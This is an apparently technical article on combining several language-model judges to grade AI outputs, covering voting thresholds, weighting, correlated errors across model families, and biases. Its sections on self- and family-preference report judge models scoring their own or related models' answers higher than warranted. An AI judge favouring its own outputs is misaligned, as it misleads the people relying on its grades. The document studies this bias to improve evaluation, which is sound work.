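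The choice of correlation for the formula also matters. Competent judges vote alike because they respond to the same truth. In the main example, with 10% bad outputs, the votes of fully independent judges would have a correlation of 0.37. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.08, which is still above zero because bad outputs are harder for every judge. Someone with reference labels can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation separately for good and bad outputs.

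### Setting the threshold from the costs

How many accepting votes to require depends on what the mistakes cost. Let C be the cost of a false accept divided by the cost of a false reject. Accepting an output is the cheaper choice when

P(good | votes) / P(bad | votes) > C

The left side is the odds that the output is good, given the votes. It equals the odds before voting, here 9 to 1, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely those votes are for a good output as for a bad one. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes the same rule for combining decisions from sensors such as radars. If the sensors are independent and equally reliable, the rule simplifies to counting votes and comparing the total with a threshold.

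The table applies this to the three judges, again with 10% bad outputs.

| Accepting votes | Odds of good, independent | Chance of bad, independent | Odds of good, ρ = 0.4 | Chance of bad, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 0.35% | 67 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 13% | 3.4 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 87% | 1.07 | 48% |
| 0 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.23 | 81% |

If a false accept is five times as bad as a false reject, the panel should accept an output only when the odds that it is good exceed 5 to 1. Two accept votes from independent judges are enough, because they give odds of 6.4 to 1. If the judges are correlated, two accept votes give odds of 3.4 to 1, so the panel should require all three.

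Suppose the panel approves large refunds, and a wrong approval costs 100 times as much as sending a valid refund to a person for review. Automatic approval then saves money only if the odds that a refund is valid exceed 100 to 1. Three independent votes to approve would meet that threshold, but three correlated votes give odds of only 67 to 1, so a person should review every refund. A company that wrongly assumed the votes were independent would automate these approvals and lose money.

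For larger panels of identical, independent judges, solving the inequality for the number of accepting votes k gives

k > [ln(C/g) + n ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))] / ln[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]

where a and b are the shares of good and bad outputs that each judge accepts, and g is the odds of a good output before voting. With C = 5 and nine judges, k must exceed 6.1, so the panel should require seven accepting votes. Neither a simple majority nor unanimity would be the cheapest rule.

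### Weighting unequal judges

Votes from judges with different error rates should carry different weights. A program can combine the votes by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. Suppose a judge accepts good outputs with probability a and bad outputs with probability b. A vote to accept adds ln(a/b), and a vote to reject adds ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which is negative for a useful judge. The program then adds ln(g), where g is the prior odds that the output is good, and accepts the output if the total exceeds ln(C), where C is the odds threshold for acceptance.

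In the main example, a judge's acceptance adds 1.15 points and a rejection subtracts 2.64, so one rejection outweighs two acceptances. Rejections carry more information because these judges seldom reject good work. A two-to-one vote in favour of an output therefore raises the chance that it is bad from 10% to 13%, even when the judges are independent.

If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, with accuracy p, its weight in either direction is ln(p/(1 − p)). *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example of the benefit with five independent voters, two with 90% accuracy and three with 60%. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better voters alone. Weighting the votes by log-odds raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%. With these weights, the two better voters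 decide the result when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides it when they disagree.

This applies to Microsoft's suggestion of pairing one strong judge with two cheaper ones. Suppose the strong judge is 95% accurate and the others are 80% accurate. Their weights are 2.94, 1.39 and 1.39, so the strong judge outweighs the other two combined. If good and bad outputs are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to follow the strong judge every time. An equal vote would lower accuracy from 95% to 94.4%.

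Under these weights, errors that judges share count as separate evidence. If the strong judge were instead 90% accurate, its weight would be 2.20, and the two 80% judges could outvote it. With three independent judges, the panel would be right 92.8% of the time. But if the two weaker judges are the same model under different names, they always vote together and outvote the stronger judge whenever they disagree with it, so the panel is right only 80% of the time.

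*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows how to correct for dependence between judges. In its model, each pair of judges has a term that makes them more or less likely to vote together. If these terms are the same for good and bad outputs, a weighted vote is still the best rule, though its weights and threshold can differ from those calculated by assuming independence. If the terms differ, the best rule also has to score pairs of votes, because two judges may be more likely to agree on one kind of output than on the other. The paper also proves that even when every judge is better than chance, a rule that assumes independence can keep making errors at a constant rate however many judges are added.

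Agreement can even be evidence that a verdict is wrong. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is always wrong, though nobody knows which. Each of the other two is right 90% of the time, independently. A two-to-one majority is then probably correct, but a unanimous vote is certainly wrong. Real judges are unlikely to behave like this. In general, though, unanimity favours the verdict only if the judges are unanimously right more often than unanimously wrong, and we can't determine that from the votes alone.

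### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Log-odds weights require each judge's error rates, which a company normally measures against reference labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without any. Their example was medical records, where several observers might report different things about one patient and nobody knows the true answer. Applied to a panel, the algorithm works as follows:

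1. Give each output a starting probability of being good, such as its share of accepting votes.
2. Treat those probabilities as partial labels and estimate each judge's error rates. An output with a probability of 0.67 counts as 0.67 of a good output and 0.33 of a bad one. The average probability gives an estimate of how common good outputs are.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate each output's probability of being good, combining the votes as in the previous section.
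4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 2 is the M-step and step 3 is the E-step in *DawidSkene*, Toloka's documentation for a software implementation. The method gives more weight to judges that usually match the emerging consensus and less to those that often disagree with it. This works well if the judges err independently, because a judge that makes a mistake then tends to be in the minority.

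Shared errors can make the algorithm rate the wrong judges as most accurate. Suppose judges A, B and C grade 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones. All three accept every good output, and C rejects every bad one. A and B share a blind spot, so they both accept the same 60 bad outputs and reject the other 40. The algorithm starts by giving each of the 60 disputed outputs a 67% chance of being good. This rises to 86% after one round, then to 97% and 99.9%. The algorithm ends up rating A and B as perfect and C, which made no errors, as wrongly rejecting 6% of good outputs.

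The algorithm assumes that the judges err independently, so it selects the false explanation, that the disputed outputs are good, because it fits the votes better. Under that explanation, A and B have made no errors and C has made some. If the outputs are bad, A and B have made exactly the same 60 errors, which independent judges would almost never do. More votes from the same three judges would strengthen the mistake, but a person could correct it by checking a few of the disputed outputs.

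*JABER* (2026) describes a method that tracks both the probability that the current label is correct and the probability that the judges share a persistent bias, updating both as new judgments arrive. Kohli found that the Dawid-Skene algorithm and accuracy-based weights recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that a panel had lost because its judges were not independent, even when the weights were calculated from the correct answers.

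### Averages, medians and one bad judge

RoPoLL, the robust alternative to averaging mentioned earlier, rests on a model of how judges malfunction. In it, Acharya and colleagues assume that judge i normally gives scores centred on the true value y, but with probability αᵢ it gives a corrupted score from some other distribution, with mean μᵢ. The expected average is then

y + (1/n) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

The paper's proof that the bias has no limit relies on moving a single judge's corrupted mean far enough from y to produce any chosen bias. With more judges, that mean has to move proportionally further. However, the paper defines scores on a bounded scale, and the proof needs scores outside it. On a scale of 1 to 5, one judge can move the mean of n scores by at most 4/n, or 0.44 points with nine judges. If the judge malfunctions on only 10% of outputs, the average shift is at most a tenth of that.

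A weaker version of the claim holds on a bounded scale. Adding judges does not reduce the bias if the share of faulty judges stays the same. If a fifth of the judges always give 5 to outputs that deserve 1, the mean is 0.8 points too high whether the panel has five judges or fifty.

RoPoLL's robust estimator is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. The geometric median is more useful when each judge scores several qualities at once. If the true scores for two qualities are both 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 5, a judge that returns 0 and 5 is far from the others overall, although both scores are within range. The geometric median gives such a judge less influence, and it can withstand corruption of any size if fewer than half of the judges are affected.

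To test it, the researchers collected scores from 13 judges and replaced some of them with corrupted ones. The largest gain, a 540-fold reduction in typical error, came when the corrupted scores were centred 10 points above the true value on a scale from 0 to 4. Discarding scores outside that range would have removed most of them. In a more realistic test, where the corrupted scores were randomly set to either end of the scale, RoPoLL reduced one panel's error from about 1.45 points to 1.18. When the corrupted scores were all zeros, the two methods differed little.

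The zeros stood for replies that the program could not read, which made up as much as 33% of the smallest judge's replies. A panel can avoid this problem without a robust average by treating unreadable replies as missing votes. With no corruption, RoPoLL's error was usually about 1% higher than the mean's and at most 6% higher, which is a small increase in exchange for protection against a faulty judge. On a single pass-or-fail question, a panel with an odd number of judges gains nothing from using the median, because it matches the majority vote.

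Taking the median does not remove a bias that most of the judges share. The guarantee for RoPoLL assumes that the uncorrupted judges' scores are centred on the truth. If every judge gives long replies an extra point, the median also rises by a point. The median can be worse than the mean when only some judges have the bias. Suppose a long, unhelpful reply deserves a 2, but two of the three judges favour length and give it a 4, while the third gives it a 2. The mean is 3.33, but the median is 4 because the only accurate score is the outlier.

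## How often judges are wrong together, and why

Voting theory explains how correlated errors affect a panel, but measuring the correlation requires experiments. In the most detailed measurement for judges, Kohli (May 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that they amounted to about two independent votes.

### Nine judges on the same 1,000 items

Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, a standard task called natural language inference. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep", and neither implies nor contradicts "The man is famous". A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer was the reference label.

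The panel had two models from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. All nine received the same short prompt and replied with one word. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the 1,000 items.

Kohli marked each judge's answers right or wrong and calculated the correlation between the marks for each of the 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so by the effective-votes formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five of these judges averaged 1.96 effective votes, so adding the other four gained only 0.22. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been right on about 29 items and all wrong on almost none.

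Some of this could arise because certain items are hard for every judge. To allow for that, Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, as a measure of difficulty.
2. For each judge and each group, count how often the judge gave each answer to items with each reference label.
3. For every item, draw one vote per judge at random from those frequencies, each independent of the others, and take the majority.
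4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the accuracy.

The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72% of the time. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that 22-point gap, or 13.5% when using ten difficulty groups instead of three.

The study repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, a judge picks the more likely of two explanations for an event. RewardBench is the closest of the four datasets to grading an agent, because the judge picks the better of two replies to a user.

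| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted accuracy if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The shortfall shrinks as the judges get more accurate, because there are fewer errors to share, but the number of effective votes barely changes. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, but identifying that judge required reference labels.

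Other ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. On MNLI, weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates each judge's accuracy from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Dawid-Skene did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11% of the gap. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

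Drawing judges from several model families helped less than builders might expect. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI all crossed families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). The two pairs from a single developer had correlations of about 0.44. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel to seven judges with 1.93 effective votes. The smaller panel explains part of that drop, since the average group of seven had 2.09. Kohli attributes the decline to the best judges tending to miss the same hard items.

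Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, but the experiment did not examine the judges' reasoning. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the replies all left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.17.

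### Contested items and older models

The sentences in the main test were unusually contested. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected the 100 labels per item. For MNLI and SNLI, they kept only items on which exactly three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The reference label on such items can be nearly arbitrary. If 49 people choose one answer and 49 choose another, the dataset still treats one as right and counts nine judges who all choose the other as nine errors.

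Many of the panel's 51 unanimous errors were on items that people disagreed about. Thirty-six were among the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on 22 of the 51, no answer was chosen by at least half the people. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the same answer that the panel was marked wrong for.

Even so, contested items do not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The AlphaNLI items came from a complete existing dataset and were not selected for disagreement, yet the judges' errors on them had a correlation of 0.328. RewardBench does not use a crowd's majority as its answer key, and the panel had its second-lowest number of effective votes on that test. Kohli formed artificial panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the crowd's answers. On MNLI, these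 panels had 5.79 effective votes, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08.

The measure of difficulty is easier to criticize because it is based on how much people disagree, which reflects what is hard for people. Some items may be easy for people but hard for every language model, and the simulation attributes the judges' shared errors on those items to dependence between judges. Whether the cause is difficulty or dependence matters for explaining and fixing the 22-point shortfall, but a company relying on the panel would receive the same wrong verdicts either way.

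The judges are also old by late-2026 standards. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found similar correlations among newer models, although these answered questions instead of judging. Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error correlation was 0.464 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.382 on a harder one.

Chen also tested how well such averages predict the cases in which every model fails. All 67 models in one pool missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The gap did not appear for pairs and grew with pool size, so it would matter more for a panel of nine than for a panel of three.

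### Several votes from one judge

A builder who wants to avoid using several vendors might ask one judge the same question several times. Yang and colleagues measured how much the repeated votes add, using LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of replies designed to mislead judges. They ran each judge with enough randomness for its answers to vary. The correlation between repeated votes was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and between 0.664 and 0.706 for models from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

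Five votes from one Qwen judge, correlated at 0.95, are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax judge, correlated at 0.68, are equivalent to 1.34. The smallest Qwen model chose the better reply 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The beta-binomial model predicted the accuracy of each of these repeated-vote panels to within two percentage points. Panels of different judges were less accurate than they would have been if their votes were independent, even when the judges came from different model families. Yang and colleagues point out that those judges all had the same prompt.

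### Repeating the same wrong answer

Questions with several wrong answers reveal more about shared errors than accept-or-reject verdicts do, because models that err independently will often choose different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used such questions to study hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

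Models agreed on their errors more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture, and each factor added about seven percentage points in the larger dataset. More accurate pairs of models also had more overlap in their remaining errors, even when the two models came from different companies and had different architectures. Judges chosen by taking the best model from each of several developers may therefore fail on the same items, as happened with the seven-judge panel in Kohli's study.

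The pattern can be stronger in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper puts this down to shared misconceptions, often involving an attractive but incorrect option.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied repeated errors in grading. It compared three recent language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. One test used HealthBench, in which physicians had decided whether chatbots' replies to health questions met particular criteria. Jev gave the wrong verdict on 92 items, and 55.8% of the language models' verdicts on those items were also wrong.

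If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would have been 27.5%. That baseline is the rate at which each judge made the same kind of mistake on other items with the same criterion and correct answer, so it accounts for judges that are generally too strict or too lenient on a criterion. The remaining excess comes from particular replies that misled both kinds of judge.

The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch selected Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets that use graded scales, such as essay marks. The three language models gave exactly the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3%. Using more expensive models from the same developers lowered this only to 94.8%, and asking for more reasoning raised it to 97.2%.

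Disputed labels may explain part of that result. Seventy-two of the 84 confident errors came from datasets with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of these. Disputed labels cannot explain the result of the equivalent HealthBench test, because the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 especially confident errors it examined. The language models repeated those 12 errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10.

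### Favouring a judge's own family

One reason to use several families is that a judge may favour its own output, or that of related models. Measuring this is difficult because a judge that gives its own output high scores may simply have produced good output. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two by comparing judges with people. Nine models answered 596 prompts, then scored one another's 5,364 answers and their own. Three trained people also scored each answer. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

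judge's score = a + b × human score + self-preference + family preference

where *a* and *b* describe how the judge's scale relates to the human one. The self-preference term applies only when a judge scores its own answer, and the family term only when it scores another model from the same developer.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and the smallest Llama model marked its own answers down. The effects were small, about 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 for self-preference, but the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about that much, so a bias of this size could change which one ranked first. The three human raters' scores were only weakly consistent after correcting for chance agreement, which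 limits how precisely such a small effect can be measured.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a different design and found the preference in every family they tested. Four judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total. No judge evaluated its own answers.

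Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons under the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% under the other three. Yi's answers won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Checking only whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to everyone else's gives a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. That method mixes bias with answer quality, because the whole panel rated Qwen's answers strongest and Yi's weakest.

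Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Familiarity may partly explain this preference. Judges assigned the average token in a same-family answer about twice the probability of one in another family's answer, and adding predictability to the analysis reduced the preference by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a judge may also find good answers predictable.

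A judge's preference for models from its own family can change a panel's results. When one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across the four families. The models are small by current standards and all have publicly available weights, so the figure may not apply to a panel of commercial models.

### Family preference and shared errors

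Family preference, a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model family, is a separate problem from error correlation, in which several judges get the same items wrong. If a bank's agent runs on an OpenAI model, removing OpenAI's judge from the panel prevents that judge from favouring the agent. But the judges from Anthropic, Google and Mistral could still all overlook the missing written notice in a conversation.

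Shared errors can look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers using another model's answers as the key, so a wrong answer counted as correct if both models had given it. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, often most of all for models from the judge's own company. The marking took no account of which model had written an answer, so the inflation came entirely from shared errors.

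Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models assess whether fixed claims were true, to see how much a second model family helps with shared errors. To compare families, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity instead of using its written answers. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier studies.

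| Study | Task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | MNLI sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Mix of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

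Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation every time, by between 0.02 and 0.10, but did little to stop both models accepting the same false claim. With the first kind of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With the second, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a builder could gain far more by choosing the right two models than by choosing models from two different developers.

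The reason is in the formula for joint errors. If two judges accept bad outputs at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two judges would accept some of the same bad outputs even if their errors were independent. If each accepts 30% of bad outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 16.6% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%, while keeping it at 0.36 but using judges that accept only 20% of bad outputs reduces it to 9.8%. A judge from a second model family is therefore worth having if it is about as accurate as the alternative, but a weaker one can easily make the panel worse.

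### Shared training

Overlapping training data is the most common explanation for correlated errors and the hardest to test, because most developers do not disclose what they train on. The clearest evidence comes from models with a known common ancestor. In data that Kim and colleagues analysed, a Llama model and a version of it that can also process images gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. In the same data, the figure for a model from Google and one from the company Writer was 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

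A model can also learn from another developer's model. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a second judge that writes no text, Perplexity's Decider, which is a modified Qwen model. Its released code labels some of the training examples with an OpenAI model from the same family as one of the study's other judges. The language models' verdicts repeated the Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time, against an expected 47.9%. Nobody has retrained the Decider without those labels, so their contribution is unknown. Still, a panel with one judge from each company could include two judges trained on the same model's output.

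Faulty reference labels can produce the same pattern as shared training. If a label is wrong, two accurate models will both disagree with it and appear to share an error. This may be one reason more accurate models seem to make more similar errors. Gorbett and colleagues checked for this using simple factual statements whose labels are almost free of mistakes. For the first kind of probe, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 on these statements, higher than the average of 0.28 across all five datasets, so bad labels are unlikely to be the main cause there.

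### The prompt and the evidence it contains

The judges on a panel usually share one rubric, so a gap in it affects every vote. Rao and Callison-Burch found a likely example in a set of essays by people learning English, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 5. After averaging and rounding, 36.3% of the human ratings were 4 or 5. Jev and the three language models each gave a 4 or 5 at most 4.2% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions about what to forgive in a learner's essay, which the judges' version of the rubric did not mention. A majority vote cannot correct this, because Jev and all three language models were wrong on the same 64% of the ratings.

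The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the Decider, given the same level descriptions, matched the human score 51.0% of the time, nearly as often as the individual raters matched one another (51.4%). Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain its success. To test whether the missing conventions are the cause, they propose giving the judges a sample essay for each level.

It is also unclear whether giving judges different prompts would make them more independent. Kohli tried several prompts, but gave all nine judges the same one in each trial. The correlation stayed at 0.39 under a new shared prompt, but this doesn't show what would happen if three judges had three different prompts. A builder could test this on a few hundred labelled outputs, provided every prompt uses the same grading standard.

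Missing evidence should have a similar effect, though direct measurements are scarce. One dataset in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch contains ratings of whether a reply in a conversation uses a supplied fact, but in a few cases no fact was supplied. Jev was confidently wrong on one of these cases, although all the human raters agreed on the answer. The researchers cite this as a repeated error that disagreement among raters cannot explain.

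In production, the gap is more likely to be in the agent's record. If a bank's mailing system sends the written notice but the record omits that system's log, every judge may fail a conversation in which the bank did everything right. The builder has to add the log to the record. Adding a judge from another model family would not help, since it would read the same incomplete record.

### Leniency

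Judges that accept too readily will often accept the same bad output, even if their errors are otherwise independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured this effect by asking models directly whether each claim was true and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The models leaned heavily towards "yes", and the average pair jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. When they raised each model's threshold so that it accepted claims about as often as the first kind of probe did, this fell to 13.3%. The higher threshold also makes a model reject more true claims. These models answered without reasoning first, and a judge that writes out its reasons may be less inclined to say yes.

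Some of this leniency can be detected without reference labels. The researchers asked each model, in separate questions, about a claim and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. On a dataset that tests whether one text follows from another, both models in a typical pair accepted both statements 20.6% of the time. A bank could run a similar check by asking its judges whether the agent explained the written notice and, in a separate call, whether it failed to. The check doesn't catch judges that accept the false statement and reject the true one.

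Judges can also all be stricter than people. On six of the seven graded datasets in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than people did. A panel of such judges would agree on many false rejects, and a company that looked only at agreement would conclude that its agent was worse than it is.

### Length and position

Judges may prefer longer replies regardless of their content. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding harmless filler text to replies in LLMBar, and found a length bias of 54.7% for the smallest Qwen judge and about 13% for the MiniMax judges. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, judges also gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared once the analysis allowed for the human scores, because the longer answers were mostly better. A correlation between length and score therefore does not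 establish length bias. A builder can check for it by comparing a judge's scores for a reply and a padded copy of the same reply.

Order matters when a judge compares two replies. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges chose the first reply 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Ordinary inconsistency cannot produce a figure that high, because if a judge independently picks the reply it prefers with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first reply with probability q, the verdicts conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)². The Gemma judge reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, which corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

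If every judge sees the same reply first, position bias can push all their votes in the same direction. Showing each judge both orders and averaging the results cancels the bias but requires twice as many judge calls. It also turns every reversed verdict into a tie, so a judge like Gemma would contribute almost nothing to the panel. Stronger judges are more consistent, but MiniMax's M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when Yang and colleagues swapped the replies.

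Position bias does not explain the correlated errors in the nine-judge study. All nine judges favoured the first reply on RewardBench, even though they were told to ignore the order. But their errors were also strongly correlated on the sentence-pair tests, which present no competing replies.

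## Experiments comparing panels with single judges

Some experiments find that a panel of language models judges better than a single model, and others find the opposite. Much of the conflict comes from which single model the panel is compared with. A panel usually beats its average member but often loses to its best one, which a company can identify only with reference labels. The results also depend on what the researchers measure and on how evenly matched the judges are.

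### The 2024 jury experiment

The usual starting point is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Cohere. At the time, many researchers used GPT-4 as their only judge. Verga and colleagues replaced it with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

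In the main test, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. This is easier than grading an agent's work when nobody knows the right answer. The panel took a majority vote. The table shows how well the judges agreed with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
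|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 and its average member on all three datasets, but it beat its best member on only two, and by a small margin. On Natural Questions, each of the three small models alone outperformed GPT-4, partly because of GPT-4's prompt. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed about 70% of the gap with the panel.

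The panel did better on a second test, which ranked chatbots by their answers to difficult requests. Its ranking correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.883 for Haiku and GPT-3.5 and 0.817 for GPT-4.

The panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, seven to eight times as much. The panel was cheaper because its three models had low prices, and any one of them alone would have cost even less.

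### When a panel beats its best member

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about panels from the same votes if they compare the panel with different single judges. Suppose judge A is right on 90% of outputs, judges B and C are right on 70% each, and all three err independently. A majority vote differs from A's verdict only when B and C both disagree with A. They correct A's mistakes on 0.1 × 0.7², or 4.9%, of outputs, and wrongly overrule A on 0.9 × 0.3², or 8.1%. The panel is therefore right on 90 + 4.9 − 8.1 = 86.8% of outputs, which is 10 points above its average member's 76.7% but 3.2 points below A.

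If A has accuracy *a* and the other two have accuracy *p*, the panel beats A when

(1 − a)p² > a(1 − p)²

If B and C are each 70% accurate, the panel is more accurate than A alone only if A's accuracy is below 84.5%. That threshold rises to 94.1% if B and C are each 80% accurate. Three independent judges with 80% accuracy each reach 89.6% together.

Shared errors make it harder for the panel to beat A. If B's and C's errors have a correlation of 0.4 but remain independent of A's, B and C are both wrong on 17.4% of outputs instead of 9%. The panel's accuracy falls to 80.1%, which is still above its members' average but almost 10 points below A's.

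For *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, Dongxu Yang (2026) built test cases to check whether agents' memory systems can delete or replace stored facts on command. Before using a case, Yang had language models judge whether it was valid, for example whether its expected answer would still be in memory after the deletions. Ten people also labelled 100 of the cases, and the majority vote accepted 87 and rejected 13. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the majority vote on 99 cases, Qwen-2.5-72B on 79 and DeepSeek-V3 on 58.

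Yang compared the judges one at a time, but the published counts are enough to work out what a majority vote would have done. Qwen rejected 8 cases, people rejected 13, and they disagreed on 21. Since 21 is the sum of 8 and 13, Qwen and people rejected none of the same cases, so Qwen accepted all 13 invalid ones. DeepSeek also accepted all 13, since it rejected 29 cases and disagreed with people on 42. Qwen and DeepSeek would therefore have outvoted Claude on the 12 invalid cases that it caught.

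The judges' agreement with one another implies that Qwen and DeepSeek also rejected five of the same valid cases. A majority vote would therefore have matched people's judgments on 82 cases, slightly more than the average judge's 78.7 but 17 fewer than Claude. It would have accepted all 13 invalid cases, and a judge that accepted every case would have matched people on 87.

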